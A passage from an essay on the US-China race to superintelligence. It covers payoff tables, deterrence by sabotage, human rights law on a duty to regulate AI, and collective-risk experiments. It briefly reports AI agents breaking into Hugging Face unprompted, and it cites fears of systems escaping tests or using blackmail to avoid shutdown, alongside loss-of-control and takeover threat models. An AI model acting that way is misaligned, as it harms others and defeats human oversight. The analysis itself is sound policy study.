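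In Amodei's version, set out in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use the AI for military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its opponents were better off joining than competing. He later told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that a large number of very smart AI systems, able to control anything virtual, would be a source of great power. His proposal includes cooperation, but only among allies at first, and a rival would join on the coalition's terms.

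The case for racing rests on four premises:

1. ASI is feasible soon, and the first state to control it could dominate all the others.
2. An authoritarian state would use that power against freedom, and a democracy probably would not.
3. A rival is already racing or soon will be, and it would not keep an agreement to stop.
4. By racing, a democracy would have a good chance of winning and of controlling what it had built.

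Supporters of racing also have reasons to want speed apart from beating rivals. If AI can cure diseases, more people will die with every year of delay. And if researchers need powerful systems to learn how to control them, slowing AI down would slow safety research too.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other areas large enough to allow complete world domination. ASI might provide such a lead because AI systems that can do all mental work could run in huge numbers. They would speed up research and economic growth, and their owner could turn the new inventions and wealth into military power.

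Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first would be enough for a state to dominate its rivals. If AI progress were divided into numbered levels, a state at level 30 might easily dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner would therefore need a wide lead, and several things could keep the lead narrow. Followers can often catch up more cheaply than leaders can advance, partly because they can train their own systems on the leader's outputs. They can also steal the leader's system. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, but keeping out a powerful state that has made the theft a top priority requires level 5. Even a state that kept its lead would have to manufacture drones and other weapons in large numbers, and robotics has advanced more slowly than AI.

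Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Some analysts fear that ASI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even an ASI would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

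Those who expect a decisive advantage can answer that AI progress may not stay gradual. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI systems would design a better one, and a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap before a rival could copy or steal anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress also makes loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its ASI has no advantage. Their reply is a reason to doubt that the winner would benefit, but it does not show that the gap would stay small.

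They admit that none of this is conclusive. Their reply weakens the premise of decisive power but doesn't disprove it, because a government that saw even a one-in-five chance of total defeat might still think it had to race. The risk of theft also supports a different policy from the one they favour. Aschenbrenner also worried about theft, but he concluded that American laboratories needed far better security, not that they should slow down.

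### The dangers of the race itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that if ASI would overpower any army, a race to build it is both tempting and self-defeating. They warn of loss of control, of the power a few people would gain over their own country, and of war, since a rival that expects total defeat has a reason to attack before the leader finishes.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against anyone who is sure both that ASI would be decisive and that winning would be safe. But a person can accept all the dangers they describe and still think defeat would be worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that officials could use reasoning similar to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. Katzke and Futerman therefore refute the idea that victory would bring security, but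 they do not show that losing would be any better.

Their point about power at home weakens the premise that a democracy would use ASI better than an autocracy, because the premise then depends on institutions that nobody has yet built. Still, a country with independent courts seems to have a better starting point than one without them.

Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2025 paper against racing, begin with the simpler danger that the United States might lose. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Since careful development takes longer, the least careful developer may come first. This is a weak argument against racing, because a state that holds back can also lose, but it does show that the value of racing depends on more than the value of winning.

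Their argument about war is stronger. Nobody can count AI capability the way armies count planes and missiles, so each of two rivals might think itself ahead and expect to win a war. Faster weapons would leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and a state that was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear missiles. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. A government might also be quick to strike if it believed, even wrongly, that a rival's AI could find its submarines.

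Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a race would lead to preventive war. Politicians are likely to dismiss ASI as science fiction until they see it, and neither nuclear power would lightly attack the other over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and an intelligence explosion visible from outside could provoke a similar decision. A race would also add to tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

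Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build AI carries the danger of losing control of the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this danger to answer the claim that faster AI progress means faster safety research. They accept that researchers learn more from powerful systems, but argue that a race leaves less time to study each one. If development runs twice as fast, each new generation of systems arrives in half the time, and researchers reach each level of capability knowing less about how to control systems at the previous level.

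They also borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the level of capability a developer can handle safely with the level it has reached. Safety research raises the safe level, capability research raises the actual level, and testing is meant to show when the actual level is about to exceed the safe one. But a warning is of little use to a developer that cannot stop, so much of the research meant to make a race safe is valuable only to developers that can leave it.

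Even a complete technical solution, one that makes AI do what its developers intend, would remove only one of the five ways Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list in which AI could cause a catastrophe, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. The other four are misuse by whoever controls an obedient AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines under competitive pressure. These require laws, public debate and agreements between states, which take time and cannot be worked out in secret.

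This part of the reply weakens the case for racing the most, because it challenges the premise that the winner would control the ASI it built. The argument holds even if escape is not certain, as long as racing raises the risk, which it does if it means giving up some safety for speed.

### The payoffs after the replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum changed the payoffs of their prisoner's dilemma after each stage of their argument. The table gives State A's payoffs and adds the choice those payoffs imply.

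| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | A races alone | A holds back alone | Both race | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race |
| After doubting decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Race, unless certain that B will hold back |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Hold back if at least one-third confident that B will |

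Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that at the stage shown in the third row, racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever B does. This is correct only in the strict sense, because A gets 3 either way if B holds back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse for A, and it is better whenever there is any chance that B will race. The greater dangers and smaller gains do not favour restraint on their own.

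Restraint is the better choice only in the last row, where the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. The stated reason for the increase is that cooperation brings benefits, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war, and deterrence may also help. The case for restraint therefore depends on rivals being able to sustain cooperation, which supporters of racing deny.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation does not require trust in a rival's intentions, because frontier AI still needs large computing facilities, which are fairly easy to monitor, and states could punish a breach with severe economic sanctions. They concede that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist and that better algorithms may make large facilities unnecessary. It is therefore reasonable to claim that rivals might break an agreement, but not that they will never keep one.

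The table also assumes that A does better if both states race than if A alone holds back. If a catastrophe would be harmful enough, the reverse is true, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. Partly for this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic because a state's own behaviour affects what its rival does.

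### Using a lead to buy safety

Aschenbrenner's answer to the danger of losing control was that a country with a "healthy lead" could spend part of it on safety during the intelligence explosion and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this some support, because a leader who is far ahead can take more care without falling behind. But racing does not necessarily create a lead. If both states speed up equally, the gap stays the same and both have less time.

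Rendall and colleagues object that the plan relies on several things going well. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States built ASI, and then either accept American terms or be too weak to resist them without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of this in an administration that has said it will pursue "global AI dominance". A lead can still improve safety if the government decides to slow down, but a government that has justified its actions by the need to win may find that hard.

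In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called on American companies to slow the rate at which they improve AI. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress much faster, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when AI systems were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but he now believed that an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk.

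His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
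- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Companies would go on training new systems under "pacing" in this sense, so it is not a moratorium. Amodei also still held that democracies must lead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* had stated this outright four months earlier, and in the September essay he promises that coordinated pacing would preserve the American lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports his view that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. His 2024 proposal used the lead mainly for bargaining power, while the 2026 essay also treats it as time to work on safety. Coordination with authoritarian governments is now an explicit part of the plan.

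Suppose democracies are nine months ahead and China does not slow down. They can then delay for at most nine months before China catches up. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, they would have to hold China back by other means, such as export controls on chips, or persuade it to slow down as well. Unless the lead is already very large, his plan makes cooperation with China more valuable than the 2024 proposal did.

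Supporters of racing rejected even this much restraint. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also criticized the plan, describing it as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of global AI governance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

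Other critics accept the need to slow down but think Amodei's attachment to the lead will get in the way. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and they want the United States to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects more broadly that dangers on the scale Amodei describes require rules for states outside the coalition as well. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, objects to Amodei's description of China as "militarily existential". Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though he admits the study did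 not look at political leaders.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. His reply combines the doubt about decisive advantage with Katzke and Futerman's argument, and it seriously challenges Amodei, who himself believes that AI may escape control.

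### Whether China is racing to ASI

The case for racing is much weaker if China is not racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that many developers published their most advanced models for anyone to use. States racing for world domination would be unlikely to allow this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, found no support in Chinese public statements, investment or the concentration of resources for the view that China was racing to AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They added that the United States had not consistently behaved as if it were racing either, since it had allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

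Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that people associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to ASI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have spread this story through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, for purposes that include winning lighter regulation and military partnerships. The companies' interest in the claim does not make it false, but it is a reason to want independent evidence. The sceptical evidence is not fully independent either, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored the research behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely heavily on his work.

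On the other side, Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic attributes this partly to smuggled chips and the use of American chips in foreign data centres. Chinese companies have also begun to talk about superintelligence, and in September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, named it as his company's goal.

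Ability and corporate ambition do not prove that the Chinese state is racing. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will have only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. A government with so few chips may think it cannot win a race and prefer to spread useful AI through its economy. It might also race in secret, or wait until it has more chips. Public evidence can show that there is no open national effort more reliably than it can rule out a hidden one.

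For an agreement, what China might do later also matters more than what it does now, because a country that is not racing today could start tomorrow if it saw a chance to win. The sceptics have seriously weakened the claim that the United States must race because China already is, but they have not shown that China would stay out of a race if the United States slowed down.

American behaviour could determine whether China races. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman argues that talk of a struggle for national survival helps to create the dangerous world it describes. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States is building a machine to dominate them, they have a reason to race that they may not have had before. This is plausible, but American restraint would weaken that reason only if Chinese leaders believed the restraint was real, and the export controls that most supporters of a democratic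 lead want to keep would make it harder to believe.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an alternative to both racing and trust, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Under their scheme, a state that saw a rival making a bid for ASI would sabotage the project, first through covert interference, then through open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres. Every state would expect this, so none would make a bid. They think self-interest is enough to sustain the arrangement, because sabotage costs less than an enormous race and is more likely to succeed.

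The argument depends on states being able to detect a dangerous project and disable it without starting a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt this. Cyberattacks have rarely caused severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. Important AI projects will have better security than most targets, and they may use AI to find and repair their weaknesses. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, states would have only missiles left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training an ASI inside, and the two could be at nuclear war within hours.

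Deterrence also works only if everyone knows about the threat. A government that regards ASI as harmless or impossible may go ahead with its AI work without realising that this could provoke an attack. And while nuclear rivals can agree on what a missile is, the level of AI that counts as a bid for dominance is unclear and changes as the technology advances.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over apparently harmless research. That doubt applies here too, since a threat deters only those who believe it. But the same doubt also weakens the argument that a race would lead to preventive war. Critics of racing cannot assume that states are ready to attack when they describe the dangers of a race and then assume the opposite when they discuss deterrence. Both criticisms can be right only if nobody is sure what a threatened state would do. A threat might then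 be too doubtful to stop a project but still serious enough to lead to war.

The objections show that sabotage is an unreliable basis for lasting safety, but not that it is worse than a race. A race also carries a risk of nuclear escalation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say which risk is greater. They see some value in using deterrence to gain time, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's victory seemed close. But as algorithms improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites, a forbidden project might no longer need a large data centre that others could find and attack. States that relied on sabotage would therefore have to reach an agreement before the threat stopped working.

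## Whether human rights law already requires states to act

Most states have promised to protect human life, and some lawyers argue that this promise already obliges them to act against the risk of extinction from AI. Such a duty would apply regardless of self-interest, which will not lead a government to restraint if it values victory highly enough or expects its rival to cheat.

### The right to life as a duty to protect

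The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a 1966 UN treaty with more than 170 member states. Under article 6, every human being has a right to life, the law must protect that right, and a state may not take life arbitrarily.

Eighteen independent experts monitor the Covenant and publish interpretations of it, called general comments. In the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, they read article 6 as requiring a state to protect people from threats that come from others, as well as to refrain from killing them itself. Several parts of this duty bear on AI:

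- States must adopt laws or other measures against all "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from private people and companies.
- The measures must be reasonable, but they need not impose a disproportionate burden on the state.
- A state may violate the right to life by ignoring a threat even if nobody dies.
- A state must regulate activities on its territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad.
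- Where necessary, states should have plans for disasters such as radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks.

A government cannot suspend the right to life, even in a war or national emergency. Declaring the race to ASI an emergency would therefore not remove its duty to protect life, though the Committee accepts that an emergency may affect which protective measures a state has to take.

General comments carry authority, although they do not bind states as the Covenant does. In 2010 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said that it gave "great weight" to the Committee's interpretations.

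The Committee mentions AI only indirectly, in a paragraph on autonomous weapons. It says states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life, which puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon. The Committee is stricter about nuclear weapons, which it wants states to stop developing and to destroy, in line with their international obligations. An earlier comment, reproduced by LCNP, an American association of lawyers who campaign for nuclear disarmament, counted the design, testing and possession of nuclear weapons among the greatest threats to the right to life. So there is a precedent for treating a technology as a human rights problem before anyone uses it, although the nuclear powers kept their weapons.

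### From an uncertain risk to a duty to regulate

The fullest attempt to apply this law to human extinction comes from three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue in five steps:

1. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but they generally accept that the risk is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it applies to AI.
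3. The principle obliges states to act against such a risk and does not merely permit them to.
4. The right to life contains the same duty of precaution, and bodies already exist that can hear complaints about it.
5. States must therefore regulate AI development, including development by private companies.

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Its best-known wording, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, deals with environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle has since spread to public health, chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They also point out that it was about people from the beginning, since the Declaration placed human beings at the centre of its concerns.

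For the third step they rely mainly on the law of the sea. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a state sponsoring a company to explore the deep seabed fails in its duty of care, or due diligence, if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the science is incomplete. A state that hosts AI companies is in a similar position, because a private firm does the dangerous work and only the state can regulate it. The European Court of Human Rights also cited the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had failed to assess the risks of an industrial plant properly and to inform the public about them.

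In its weaker form, the principle only gives states a defence when they restrict something. A government that banned a dangerous AI product could answer a trade complaint by citing respected scientists, even if most experts disagreed with them. In its strongest form, the principle would require developers to prove that a system was safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI, because the developer has most of the information, but concede that it lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in this way in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

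The European Court of Human Rights has made the duty more concrete by holding that states must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of activities that endanger life. For AI, this might mean requiring companies to get a licence before training the most powerful systems, protect those systems against theft and admit inspectors. Druzin and colleagues do not say which rules states should choose, but they add that developers should bear more responsibility for going ahead when they cannot predict what their system will do.

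Human rights treaties do not bind companies directly, so they apply to AI developers only through the duties of states. The UN's guiding principles on business and human rights set out how companies should respect those rights, but they are not legally binding. If a private laboratory built an unsafe ASI, the legal complaint would be against its government for allowing it.

### The disputed status of precaution

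International law comes mainly from treaties, custom and general principles. Custom is what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. A treaty binds only the states that join it, but custom and general principles can bind all states. So whether precaution can bind all states depends on whether it is part of this general law or only of particular treaties.

The authorities disagree about the status and scope of the precautionary principle. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary principle. In its 2011 opinion, the law of the sea chamber saw only a "trend" towards making it part of customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who supports a strong duty of precaution, argued in 2007 that in general international law it was restricted to the environment. Druzin and colleagues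 cite these authorities, mostly in footnotes, but in their main text they treat the principle's wide scope as fairly secure. It would be safer to call its extension to AI a reasonable proposal for developing the law.

The fact that nobody can rule extinction out is also a weaker starting point than it looks. Almost any new technology has a non-zero chance of causing a disaster, and a duty to regulate all of them on that ground would be absurd. The seabed chamber set a higher standard by asking for plausible indications of risk. Warnings from leading researchers may meet that standard, but then the legal argument depends on how good the researchers' reasons are.

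Critics of AI regulation object that precaution would mean giving up definite benefits because of speculative fears. Some rely on Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who argued that a strong precautionary principle can paralyse governments, because acting and failing to act both carry risks. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases he supports a large margin of safety, using the cheapest effective means.

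But the exception does not settle the argument about racing. Supporters of a race fear that an authoritarian state could use ASI to rule the world permanently. That would also be catastrophic and irreversible, and nobody can estimate its probability either. If precaution requires action against both dangers, a government cannot use it to decide which to accept when reducing one increases the other. Precaution more clearly supports measures that reduce the danger of losing control without giving up much of a lead, such as testing and better protection against theft.

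### How foreseeable the harm must be

Under the right to life, a state's duty to act depends on whether a threat is reasonably foreseeable. Courts have set very different standards for foreseeability. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of particular people. In 1997, the court rejected a complaint from people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown that its operation exposed them to a specific and imminent danger. By that standard, a complaint about a future ASI would almost certainly fail.

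Druzin and colleagues prefer a line of cases about dangerous activities, in which the same court required states to regulate hazards such as a rubbish tip and a reservoir without waiting for a threat to a named person. They also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered a complaint from people on low-lying islands who expected the sea to make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The threat did not have to be imminent for the Committee to consider it.

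These cases support the argument less than Druzin and colleagues suggest. The rubbish tip had exploded and the reservoir had flooded homes before the judges ruled, so the courts could see what the authorities had overlooked. In the Australian case, the Committee found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, partly because 10 to 15 years left time for protective measures. An international body may therefore recognise a distant danger and still decline to hold a state responsible for it.

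ASI combines the difficulties of both kinds of case. No comparable disaster has occurred, and after human extinction there would be no court to hear a complaint. Yuval Shany, lead author of the general comment, argued that states cannot wait until the last minute and must deal with the causes of a violation. This is a strong reason to apply the duty early, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough for a court.

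Governments would at least find it hard to claim that they had not been warned. The heads of leading AI companies have signed a statement about extinction, and China's representative at the 2023 AI Safety Summit described AI technologies as uncertain and unexplainable. Smaller disasters are easier to foresee. A government can expect criminals to use AI for cyberattacks, which the general comment already lists among the disasters to plan for. The case for a duty to regulate is therefore strongest for misuse and familiar kinds of accident, and weakest for extinction, where Druzin and colleagues most want to apply it.

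### People in other countries

The catastrophe claim depends on harm crossing borders, so the law must also cover people who live outside the state where the danger starts. The UN Human Rights Committee believes it does, if the effect on their lives is direct and reasonably foreseeable. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2017 that states can be responsible for significant damage abroad from activities on their territory. Druzin and colleagues think the same rule clearly covers AI.

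Some courts and governments disagree. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant protects only people who are both on a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction, a reading that follows the wording of Article 2. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a case in which young people from Portugal had sued 32 other countries over their greenhouse gas emissions. It held that contributing to climate change in Portugal did not by itself give those countries jurisdiction over people there. A claim that American AI development endangers people in Portugal would face the same obstacle.

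This dispute over the limits of a state's duties to foreigners matters less for extinction than for most other harms. An ASI that killed everyone would also kill the people of the state that built it, whom that state must protect on any reading of the Covenant. The dispute matters more when the harm falls mainly on foreigners, for example when a government uses AI to dominate its rivals or lets its companies sell surveillance systems to a repressive regime.

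### The duty to cooperate

States could fulfil a duty to regulate AI by each licensing its own laboratories, without cooperating with one another. The broadest legal basis for a duty to cooperate is the UN Charter, which binds both the United States and China. Article 1 lists international cooperation in solving economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems and in promoting human rights among the UN's purposes. In articles 55 and 56, members pledge to take joint and separate action, in cooperation with the UN, to solve such problems and promote respect for human rights. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that states have a duty to cooperate with one another regardless of their political and economic systems.

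These terms are wide enough to include AI, although they predate it. A technology that could kill people across borders or help governments oppress them is an international humanitarian problem on any ordinary reading. The duty's requirements are much less clear. A government could satisfy it by attending talks in good faith, even if it refused every proposal for a moratorium, because the duty does not oblige states to reach an agreement, let alone accept a particular one.

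Courts have defined the duty to cooperate more specifically when faced with a particular danger. In 2001 Ireland asked the law of the sea tribunal to stop the United Kingdom from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The tribunal did not stop the plant, but held that "prudence and caution" required the two states to exchange information about its risks and devise ways to deal with them. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that customary law obliges states to cooperate in good faith to prevent significant harm to the climate. Both cases concerned the environment, where states already had treaties and decades of practice.

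Applied to AI, such a duty would most naturally require states to warn each other about accidents and consult each other about risks, which are among the least demanding forms of cooperation. It would not plausibly require a halt to ASI. The nearest precedent for a stronger duty is the duty to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but that began with a treaty written for the purpose, and no comparable treaty on ASI exists.

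The right to life does not fill this gap, because states may choose how to protect it. A government that believed its people would be safest if it won the race could claim that racing met its duty, provided it took reasonable precautions. A court could criticise a lack of precautions far more easily than decide who was right about China. Existing law therefore supports domestic safety rules better than it supports the claim that states must agree to stop.

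### Enforcement and the major AI powers

Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because it has tribunals. Someone who wants to test the precautionary principle may struggle to find an international court with jurisdiction, while human rights bodies already hear complaints, including some about climate change. But these bodies have little reach over the United States and China, the states that matter most. The UN Human Rights Committee can consider complaints from individuals only against states that have accepted a separate protocol, which neither country has done. The United States has not joined the American Convention on Human Rights, so the Inter-American Court cannot hear a case against it, and China belongs to no regional human rights court. A complaint against the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has better prospects because the European Court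 of Human Rights can rule against the British government.

China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, or formally consented to be bound by it. Signing alone obliges a state, at most, not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also part of customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty. This argument is strong for the ban on arbitrary killing, which hardly any government openly disputes. It is much less certain that customary law includes everything the Committee has read into article 6, such as duties about uncertain threats from private companies. Those duties would bind China only if states in general accept them as law, and a committee's interpretation of a treaty is not enough to prove that they do.

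The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, but declared that its main provisions would not take effect in American courts without further legislation. The US government therefore has an international duty that is hard to enforce at home or abroad. Even where human rights bodies have jurisdiction, they rely mostly on publicity and persuasion.

Weak enforcement is a particular problem for this argument. Druzin and colleagues describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma and present law as the solution, yet they define the dilemma as a barrier to cooperation where no third party enforces agreements. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a duty without an enforcer would barely change the payoffs. If it is an assurance game, the same duty could help by giving each government a reason to expect restraint from the other, but only if both accepted that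 the duty existed.

### Türk's appeal to the states that host AI

Volker Türk, the UN's most senior human rights official, has asked for much of what the legal argument would require. In *HRC 63* (2026), his speech opening the Human Rights Council's 63rd session on 7 September 2026, he told the Council's 47 member states that he shared a fear voiced inside the AI industry that the most advanced systems might be an "existential risk to humanity". He considered a system too powerful if it broke out of its test environment or resorted to blackmail to avoid being switched off. Katanich's *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* connects the remark to the incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

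Türk wanted "cast iron guarantees" of safety before it was too late. As a minimum, he called for three things:

- The countries that host AI and those involved in its supply chains, which would include the makers of advanced chips, should agree on red lines.
- There should be independent verification.
- AI companies should work together much more closely on security.

He also announced that he would write to AI companies and urge them to reduce the risks within their control.

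Türk treated both the risk of extinction and AI's existing harms as human rights problems, although critics in 2023 had presented them as competing concerns. He criticised the power of "a handful of men" over AI, raised its effects on employment, democracy and the environment, and reported that digital surveillance was becoming a stronger tool of repression in countries including Angola, Myanmar and Serbia. He was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before, and he joined calls for a ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement.

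Türk's speech was an appeal, not a legal ruling. He described what the world needs without accusing the states that host AI of breaking the Covenant, and a High Commissioner cannot compel them to act. Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports that Türk won his second term in July despite opposition from Moscow and Washington, so one of the two main governments he needed to persuade had not wanted him reappointed. He also warned the Council that chronic underfunding was endangering the work of the treaty bodies, including the Human Rights Committee, which are the expert committees that monitor human rights treaties.

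### The Council of Europe's convention

One treaty already applies human rights to AI by name. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU and 11 states that are not Council members, including the United States, also took part in the negotiations. States anywhere in the world may join.

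The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires states that join it to ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, with stricter measures where harm is more likely or more severe. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must be able to obtain information about it and to complain. Each state must also consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it regards as incompatible with human rights. Because each state decides this for itself, the convention sets no common red lines. Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address extinction.

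The convention's rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. Each state must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the rules to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Most frontier AI developers are private companies that do not act on behalf of public authorities, so their obligations under the convention would depend heavily on the country they are in.

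The convention also has large exceptions. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still comply with international law, including human rights law. National defence is outside the convention altogether. Research and development are exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could therefore keep intelligence surveillance and a military ASI project largely outside the convention. A dangerous test at a private laboratory might be covered, but only if the state recognised the danger in time.

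Albania signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). They include the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the United States, which signed in September 2024 under President Biden, but not China. The convention will enter into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but it is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three. After Albania signed, the Dutch government's treaty register still gave no date for the convention to take effect for the EU (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

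## Experiments, simulations and surveys on willingness to cooperate

Besides modelling what self-interested states should do and examining their legal commitments, researchers have studied whether people actually cooperate against a shared danger. Some have given groups real money and let them decide how much to pay to avert a disaster. Others have asked officials to act out an AI crisis, or have asked scientists and the public what they expect and want.

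### Paying to avert a shared loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, described in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They divided students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account without talking to the others. If the group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had not paid in. If it collected less, they risked losing that money too, with a probability of 90 per cent in ten of the groups, 50 per cent in another ten and 10 per cent in the rest.

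A fair share was €20, or €2 per round. The table shows what a student would keep after paying that share in a group that succeeded, and what a student could expect to keep after paying nothing in a group that failed.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Kept after paying a fair share | Expected after paying nothing | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
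| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

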